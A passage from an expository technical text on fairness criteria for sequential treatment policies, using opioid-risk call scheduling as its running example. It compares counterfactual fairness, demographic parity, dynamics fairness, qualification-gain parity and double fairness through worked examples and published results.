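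Correction can make a fair policy unfair when the attribute has little or no effect. Suppose sex has no effect on reported pain, but a model wrongly estimates that men report 0.3 points more. For a woman who reports 5, the correction produces the list (5, 5.3), her estimated reports as a woman and as a man. Had she been a man, she would also have reported 5, but the list would have been (4.7, 5). The averages are 5.15 and 4.85, so a policy that assigns a live call when the average is at least 5 would give her one only as a woman. An unaware policy with the same threshold would have used 5 in both cases and treated her fairly.

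Analysts should therefore compare any corrected policy with the unaware one rather than assume that correcting is safer. The simulator results are also a reason not to always choose the method with the weakest assumptions, because that method has to estimate more from the same records.

### What fairness costs in reward

In the synthetic tests, the full policy earned the most reward, and fairer policies generally earned less. For example, increasing the number of quantiles from nine to 99 in the cube-root environment lowered the policy's unfairness score from 0.085 to 0.044 and its value from −3.19 to −3.30. With nine quantiles, the policy kept more of the attribute's influence, some of which helped it earn reward.

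The PowERED records don't show a clear trade-off. Zhang and colleagues' estimates of policy value were:

| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.04 | 56.92 | 57.02 | 57.04 |
| Full | 57.25 | 57.26 | 57.49 | 57.35 |
| Unaware | 57.38 | 57.36 | 57.49 | 57.47 |
| FLAP, by rank | 57.33 | 57.27 | 57.48 | 57.37 |
| Q-averaging | 57.30 | 57.21 | 57.44 | 57.43 |
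| Residual method | 57.28 | 57.19 | 57.37 | 57.36 |
| Quantile method | 57.27 | 57.26 | 57.28 | 57.41 |

The full policy beat random choice by only 0.21 to 0.47, while the standard deviations across seeds ranged from 0.46 to 0.77. The unaware policy's value was at least as high as the full policy's for every attribute, although it had less information. This suggests the differences are mostly noise.

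The differences are also tiny in practice. These values treat the programme as continuing forever, with a maximum of 60, so a gain of 0.47 amounts to about 0.05 points a week on the seven-point risk scale. Patients' reported risk was already low, which left little room for any policy to improve it. If choosing calls at random barely worsens outcomes, any restriction on how a system chooses them will also appear to do little harm, so these results don't show that a policy can be made fair without making it less effective.

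The PowERED simulator gives more precise values because Zhang and colleagues could run each policy on 10,000 artificial patients. The quantile method kept 86% of the full policy's gain over random choice for education, 70% for ethnicity, 93% for sex and 78% for age. For ethnicity, FLAP kept 84% and was also fairer, so the quantile method's extra loss there brought no added fairness. The gains were again less than a tenth of a point a week.

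The results for the interns were similar. On the real records, all the learned policies had values between 69.90 and 70.07, compared with 69.74 for random choice, with standard deviations of 0.35 to 0.52. In the simulator, the residual method kept 95% of the full policy's gain and the quantile method kept 93%. A setting where the choice of action strongly affects people would be a much better test of how much fairness lowers a policy's value.

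### Who has tested these policies

Nearly all this evidence comes from one research group. Five people worked on both papers, including John Piette, first author of the 2023 article on PowERED's learning system. The same six people wrote the quantile paper and Zhang and colleagues' PyCFRL paper. They have published their code, and other researchers can request both datasets, so an outside team could repeat the analyses with a different audit model.

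No published trial appears to have used this kind of policy to choose real patients' treatment. Such a trial could test whether the policy reduces opioid risk as much as an unrestricted one. It would also show how well the policy works when pain reports are missing, as they often were in PowERED. But it couldn't measure the unfairness score directly, because each patient would get calls under only one value of the sensitive attribute.

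## Group rates, outcomes and what equal treatment leaves open

Researchers running a trial of that kind could still measure how often each group of patients got each type of call, and how much each group's opioid risk fell, without estimating any counterfactuals. The per-step test is closely tied to action rates but not to outcomes, so a policy can pass it perfectly while one group does much worse than another.

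### Equal action rates at every step

A policy satisfies demographic parity at step *t* if every action is equally common in every group:

P(Aₜ = a | Z = z) = P(Aₜ = a | Z = z′)

for every action a and every pair of attribute values. If 22% of Hispanic patients get a live call in week 5, then 22% of other patients must get one too.

A policy that passes the per-step test also satisfies demographic parity at every step, under two conditions. It must have made all the decisions itself from the first step, and the sensitive attribute must have no causes in common with the noise, so that the noise has the same distribution in every group. Most of the proof is already in place. For a policy that runs from the start, a person with noise values u gets each sequence of actions with the same probability whatever her attribute. Let qₜ(a, u) be the probability that she gets action a at step *t*. The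 rate in a group is the average of qₜ over that group's noise values:

P(Aₜ = a | Z = z) = E[qₜ(a, U) | Z = z] = E[qₜ(a, U)].

The last expression doesn't contain z, so every group has the same rate. The same argument works for whole sequences, so, for example, the same share of each group would go all 12 weeks without a live call.

The result can fail if either condition fails. The clinic whose new software repeats each patient's first call passes the test every week, but its rates differ completely between the groups. In the earlier example of childhood poverty, patients who left school early tend to have higher values of the noise U. A rule that assigns a live call whenever U is at least 0 still passes the test, but it gives these patients more live calls than others get.

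When both conditions hold, an auditor can use group rates to detect an unfair policy without modeling the noise. Suppose 30% of one group and 22% of the other get a live call in the first week, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance. Switching the attribute must then change a patient's probability of a live call by at least 8 percentage points on average, because the difference between the group averages can't exceed the average size of the individual changes.

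Equal rates don't prove that a policy is fair, though. In the pain model S = 6 − 2Z + U, with U symmetric around zero, a policy could give live calls to group members who report 4 or less and to nonmembers who report 6 or more. Half of each group would get a live call, but anyone whose U isn't exactly zero would have got the opposite decision with the other attribute value, so the unfairness score is 1. Zhang and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which a university admits equal shares of women and men but picks only the women who faced the fewest barriers at school.

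They also measured the gap in action rates between the two groups in their two main simulated environments, averaging its absolute size over 20 steps. In both environments, the quantile method had the smallest gap of any method except random choice. This is reassuring but adds little to the earlier results. Because the simulated attribute shares no causes with the noise and the policies ran from the first step, a policy with a low unfairness score should have similar action rates in both groups.

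### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

In a 2022 paper, Rosenblatt and Witter argue that for single decisions, counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically the same. They show that a counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change can make any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. In their experiments, two simple benchmark algorithms were fairer, more accurate and faster than three existing methods for counterfactual fairness. They propose the more concrete goal of preserving the order of people within each group. Silva, who co-wrote the original 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness, replied in 2024 that the equivalence fails on closer examination.

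Silva is right about the definitions. Suppose a rule gives live calls to the half of each group that reports the most pain. If more noise means more reported pain in both groups, changing a patient's group leaves their rank within the group the same, and the rule is counterfactually fair. If more noise means more reported pain in one group but less in the other, changing a patient's group always reverses the decision. The data and the group rates are identical in the two cases, so demographic parity can't distinguish them.

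The 2022 argument still matters in practice, because an analyst who assumes that ranks carry over, as the rank version of FLAP does, can make a single decision fair by ranking people within their groups.

With repeated decisions, a policy can meet one criterion and fail another even when noise always pushes states in the same direction. Suppose a policy in the environment of the three-step example chooses its action at step 1 by a fair coin toss, then takes action 1 at step 2 for the half of each group with the highest states. The action rates are equal across groups at both steps, and the policy preserves the order within each group.

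A person with Z = 0 and noise values of −1 and 0.56, who gets action 0 from the coin, has states of −1.3 and −0.6. Her group's median at step 2 is about −0.91, so she gets action 1. With Z = 1, her states would have been −0.3 and 0.31, and that group's median is about 0.63, so she would have got action 0. Getting action 0 instead of action 1 at the first step lowers the state at step 2 much more for people with Z = 1, so she would have ranked lower among them.

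*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2023) treats group fairness at every step as the goal in its own right. Its learning algorithms have guarantees on both the reward lost and the violation of the constraints. These guarantees apply to problems that have a limited number of states and actions and that the learner goes through repeatedly. Unlike the per-step test, constraints on group rates don't require estimating counterfactual states, but the treatment of the woman in the last example would not violate them.

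Like the per-step test, demographic parity does not account for need, so it requires equal shares of live calls even if one group is in more pain. The equal opportunity criterion requires equal rates only among people who qualify, such as patients who would need a counsellor, but applying it requires knowing who those patients are.

### Equal treatment with unequal results

A policy that always chooses the same action passes the per-step test and satisfies demographic parity whatever the equations are. If everyone always gets action 1 in the environment of the three-step example, the average state for Z = 0 settles at −1.4, the solution of S = −0.7 + 0.5S. For Z = 1, it settles at 2.5, the solution of S = 0.5 + 0.8S.

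The simulation's reward, leaving out noise, is

R = −0.3 + 0.3S + 0.5Z + 0.5A + 0.2SZ + 0.7SA − ZA.

The long-run averages for three policies are:

| Policy | State, Z = 0 | State, Z = 1 | Reward, Z = 0 | Reward, Z = 1 | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | −1.4 | 2.5 | −1.20 | 2.70 | yes |
| Always action 0 | −1.125 | −0.2 | −0.64 | 0.10 | yes |
| Action 0 if Z = 0, action 1 if Z = 1 | −1.125 | 2.5 | −0.64 | 2.70 | no |

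Both constant policies have an unfairness score of 0, but the gap between the groups' average states is 3.9 under one and 0.925 under the other. If the groups are of equal size, the average reward per step is 0.75 for always taking action 1 and −0.27 for always taking action 0, so a designer choosing between the two by policy value would pick action 1. People with Z = 0 would then get an average reward of −1.20 per step instead of −0.64.

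The third policy gives each group whichever constant action suits it better. Compared with "always action 1", it makes people with Z = 0 better off and nobody worse off, but it fails the test at every step. It also leaves a reward gap of 3.34. Someone who cares only about equal results would prefer "always action 0", which narrows the gap to 0.74, mainly by making people with Z = 1 worse off.

### Inequality that the environment creates

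One way to judge these gaps is to trace their source. In *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues separate the inequality that decisions cause from the inequality that would arise even if everyone got the same decisions. They define *dynamics fairness* as the absence of any direct effect of the sensitive attribute on the reward or the next state, so two people in the same state who get the same action can expect the same reward and next state, whatever their groups.

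To detect violations, they calculate what they call a natural direct effect. For the next state S′, with z₀ and z₁ as the two attribute values, it is

Σ [E(S′ | z₁, s, a) − E(S′ | z₀, s, a)] · P(s, a | z₀),

where the sum covers all states s and actions a. The formula takes the states and actions that occur in one group and asks how much better people from the other group would do from there. The version for rewards replaces S′ with R. Every term is an average or a frequency in the records, so the analyst doesn't need to recover anyone's noise, though hidden common causes would still distort the result.

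Under "always action 1", the average state of people with Z = 0 stays at −1.4. Someone with Z = 1 in that state would move to 0.5 + 0.8 × (−1.4) = −0.62 on average. The direct effect of Z on the next state is 0.78, so the dynamics are unfair. Under "always action 0", the direct effect is 0.46.

Deng and colleagues also split the reward gap into a direct part and a part that passes through states and actions. For "always action 1", the gap of 3.90 is the sum of a direct part of −0.78 and a part of 4.68 that comes through the higher states of people with Z = 1. To an auditor who checks only the rewards, the environment appears to favour people with Z = 0. The auditor also needs to check the effect on next states, which explains the large second part. Even then, the method treats the current gap in states as inherited from the past, although the same unfair environment may have produced it a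 few steps earlier.

A nonzero direct effect proves that the dynamics are unfair, but unfair dynamics can also produce a direct effect of zero across a group. With action 0, the direct effect at state S is 0.8 + 0.3S, which is positive when S is above −2.67 and negative when it is below. The positive and negative effects would cancel in a group whose states were spread evenly around −2.67.

Deng and colleagues conclude from this that different treatment is necessary for equal long-term well-being when the dynamics are unfair, but should be kept to a minimum when they are fair. A policy that passes the per-step test would therefore be acceptable to them in a fair environment, once any inherited gap had closed, but in an unfair one it would have to start compensating the disadvantaged group.

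Their algorithm, InsightFair, follows this rule. It learns a model of the environment, estimates the direct effects, and plans different actions for the groups if it finds a violation. Deng and colleagues tested it in a simulation where an agent sends resources to deal with incidents such as rat infestations in two communities. When the environment was unfair, InsightFair earned slightly less reward than a standard algorithm or one that had to treat both communities alike, but it left a considerably smaller gap in well-being. An algorithm that aimed for equal states also narrowed the gap, but it lost more reward because it held back the better-off community. When the environment was fair but the communities started out unequal, InsightFair treated them identically at most steps once their states had converged. These results are averages over five runs of an invented environment, so they show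 that the rule can work but not how often real environments are unfair.

### Who gains while a policy runs

In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) measure how much each group gains under a policy rather than looking for the source of inequality. The analyst chooses a function that scores changes in a person's qualifications, such as her credit score. A policy has *qualification gain parity* if the expected total gain is the same for both values of the sensitive attribute.

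This distinguishes the two constant policies. Let the gain be the change in state. In the long run, "always action 1" lowers the average for Z = 0 from −0.3 to −1.4, a loss of 1.1, and raises the average for Z = 1 from 0.7 to 2.5, a gain of 1.8, so the groups' gains differ by 2.9. Under "always action 0", the losses are 0.825 and 0.9, a difference of 0.075. But equal gains would leave the original difference of 1 between the groups unchanged. Lear and Zhang have another version that also counts this starting difference, which gives a gap of 3.9 for "always action 1" and 0.925 for "always action 0".

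They split the difference in gains into three effects by imagining a policy that never gives anyone the treatment, which is a loan in their experiments and action 1 here:

- The direct effect is the immediate extra gain from each treatment.
- The indirect effect arises because past treatments have moved people to states from which they would gain or lose different amounts without further treatment.
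- The spurious effect is the difference that would arise if nobody got the treatment.

Over the first two steps of "always action 1", the difference in gains is 1.47, the sum of a direct effect of 1.67, an indirect effect of −0.32 and a spurious effect of 0.12. Almost all of the widening gap therefore comes from the action itself working better for one group. The indirect effect is negative because action 1 lifts people with Z = 1 to states that would drop back further if the treatment stopped.

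Lear and Zhang connect the direct effect to *benefit fairness*, which Plecko and Bareinboim proposed in 2023. It requires that people who would benefit equally from a treatment have equal chances of getting it. This can conflict directly with the per-step test. In state S, choosing action 1 over action 0 raises the next state by 0.2 + 0.3S for someone with Z = 0 and by 0.6 + 0.3S for someone with Z = 1. A person with Z = 0 in state 1 therefore benefits as much as a person with Z = 1 in state −0.33, and benefit fairness requires that they have the same chance of treatment. At the first step, the per-step test instead compares the person with Z = 0 in state 1 with herself had she had Z = 1, which would put her in state 2. If a rule treats people above a threshold, the threshold for Z = 1 must be 1 point higher than for Z = 0 to pass the per-step test, but 1.33 points lower to satisfy benefit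 fairness.

Benefit fairness also does not guarantee equal gains. The policy "always action 1" satisfies it, since everyone has the same chance of receiving that action, but still produces the direct effect of 1.67. Lear and Zhang explain that benefit fairness eliminates the direct effect only if the people who come up for decisions stand to benefit equally across groups.

They tested their approach in a simulated bank, where a borrower's credit score rises one level if she repays a loan, falls one level if she defaults, and can also drift for unrelated reasons. Two policies trained for equal gains had smaller gaps than three comparison methods in all three versions of the simulation. The policy without a benefit-fairness term earned profits fairly close to those of the comparison methods, but adding the term tended to reduce profits. Training shrank the direct effect more than the indirect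 one, which makes sense because a policy has more control over its decisions than over their later consequences.

The results depend on how the analyst scores gains. Lear and Zhang used differences between cubed scores, reasoning that progress gets harder at higher levels. On this scale, moving from level 8 to level 9 is worth 9³ − 8³ = 217 before rescaling, and someone who starts at level 4 has to reach about level 6.5 to gain as much. Equal gains would therefore help a poorer group catch up, whereas they would preserve the gap if every level counted the same.

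If a policy passes the per-step test, achieving qualification gain parity would mean letting it use the sensitive attribute and adjusting its decisions until the groups' gains matched. In most environments, the policy would then fail the test. Lear and Zhang cite earlier work from their research group that found a similar conflict between long-term fairness and a ban on using the attribute directly.

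### When equal actions and equal outcomes can both hold

In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out exactly when a single decision can be fair in both action and outcome, given two groups and two possible actions. In the counterfactual version of their definitions, *action fairness* is the per-step test applied at the first step, and *outcome fairness* requires that a person's expected outcome be the same whichever group they belonged to.

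Let D₁ be how much better a person's expected outcome would be with Z = 1 than with Z = 0 if she gets action 1, and let D₀ be the same difference if she gets action 0. A policy that passes the test gives her action 1 with the same probability p in both worlds. Her expected outcomes are then equal if

pD₁ + (1 − p)D₀ = 0.

This is possible only if neither attribute value is better under both actions, which means that D₁ and D₀ have opposite signs or at least one of them is zero. The only suitable probability is then p = D₀/(D₀ − D₁), unless both differences are zero, in which case any probability works.

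For example, suppose live calls are in English and recordings are available in Spanish, and a patient's expected weekly reward is:

| | Live call | Recording | Live call with probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a native Spanish speaker | 3 | 4 | 3.67 |
| As a native English speaker | 5 | 3 | 3.67 |

Giving everyone a one-in-three chance of a live call achieves equal treatment and equal results. Deng and colleagues' rule is therefore too strong, because equal results don't require different treatment here even though the dynamics are unfair. But every patient would be better off if Spanish speakers got recordings and English speakers got live calls, with rewards of 4 and 5 respectively.

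In the three-step environment, almost nobody could have both equal treatment and equal expected reward at the first step. For the person whose first state is 0.2, the expected reward would be 1.04 higher with Z = 1 than with Z = 0 if she got action 0, and 0.74 higher if she got action 1. Both differences are positive, so any equal treatment leaves her worse off with Z = 0. Equal treatment could give equal expected rewards only if the two differences had opposite signs. That happens only for people whose first state with Z = 0 lies between −5 and −3.5, who make up fewer than one in 1,000.

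Unequal treatment wouldn't equalise her results either. Depending on the action, her expected reward is between −0.24 and 0.40 with Z = 0, and between 0.80 and 1.14 with Z = 1. An outcome-fair decision exists only if the two ranges overlap, which they don't here. Bian and colleagues' conditions express the same requirement in more technical terms.

If no policy satisfies both criteria, their method looks for policies that couldn't become fairer in actions without becoming less fair in outcomes, or the reverse. From these it selects the one with the highest value. They applied it to two datasets with gender as the sensitive attribute. The scores below are average squared differences between the two worlds, so lower is fairer, while a higher value is better:

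| Policy | Insurance: actions | Insurance: outcomes | Insurance: value | Training: actions | Training: outcomes | Training: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 0.38 | 1.10 | −9.38 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Fair actions only | 0.00 | 0.49 | −10.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Fair outcomes only | 0.04 | 0.11 | −10.23 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Double fairness | 0.02 | 0.12 | −10.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

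The insurance data cover 18,276 Belgian motor policies, and the action is to classify a driver as high-risk or low-risk. Making the actions fair removed only about half of the unfairness in outcomes. But the records contained no premiums, so Bian and colleagues generated them with a formula that charges one gender 20 more. The formula doesn't include the risk class, so this result is weak evidence of how a classification affects real customers.

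The training data cover 335 students who applied to an entrepreneurship programme, and the outcome is whether they then worked in a start-up. The policy with fair actions only was fairer than the double-fairness policy on both measures, but fewer students would have gone on to work in start-ups under it. The method allows some tolerance when it compares policies, which may be why it accepted a less fair policy with a higher value.

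Before admissions were capped, the best policy for the students was to admit everyone, which treats them all equally. Men and women had to compete for places only after Bian and colleagues set a cap of 179. The same problem arises in PowERED, because a clinic with unlimited counsellors could offer every patient a live call.

Bian and colleagues' conditions cover one decision at a time. In a sequence, equal actions in week 1 change the states from which week 2 starts, so a policy could equalise the groups' expected rewards each week and still let their health diverge.

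### The choice between equal treatment and equal results

The best argument for equal treatment is that a decision-maker controls its own decisions but not the rest of a person's life. If a clinic passes the per-step test, it can truthfully tell a patient that her ethnicity didn't affect her chance of getting a counsellor. A clinic that aims for equal results may have to tell her that she got a recording instead because people in her group were already doing well, even if she is doing badly herself.

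Equalizing results also requires measuring them accurately. In the earlier example where group B under-reports its opioid use, its recorded rewards are higher than group A's whichever calls the two groups get. A clinic trying to equalize recorded rewards would come closest by giving every live call to group A. Group B would then lose its counsellors because its members were reluctant to report their opioid use.

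However, the same action may benefit some people more than others. Bian and colleagues describe a job-training programme that admits everyone on equal terms, but lack of transport, caring responsibilities or money problems prevent some participants from finishing. Similarly, an equal chance of a call helps you less if the call is in a language you barely speak. When decisions repeat, equal treatment can even widen a gap. Under "always action 1", the gap in average states grows from 1 to 3.9, and part of that growth comes from the clinic's choice of action.

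How much weight to give equal treatment and equal results depends partly on who created the difference between groups. If a group does worse because the clinic designed its calls for a different group, the clinic has a strong reason to care about results. If the difference comes from housing or employment, equal treatment may be as much as we can reasonably expect of software that schedules calls, and other institutions are better placed to help.

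The policies in this section all choose from a fixed set of actions, but the clinic may also be able to change the actions themselves, for example by hiring Spanish-speaking counsellors or rewriting its recordings. If a redesigned action 1 worked as well for people with Z = 0 as it does for people with Z = 1, both groups would reach an average state of 2.5 under "always action 1".
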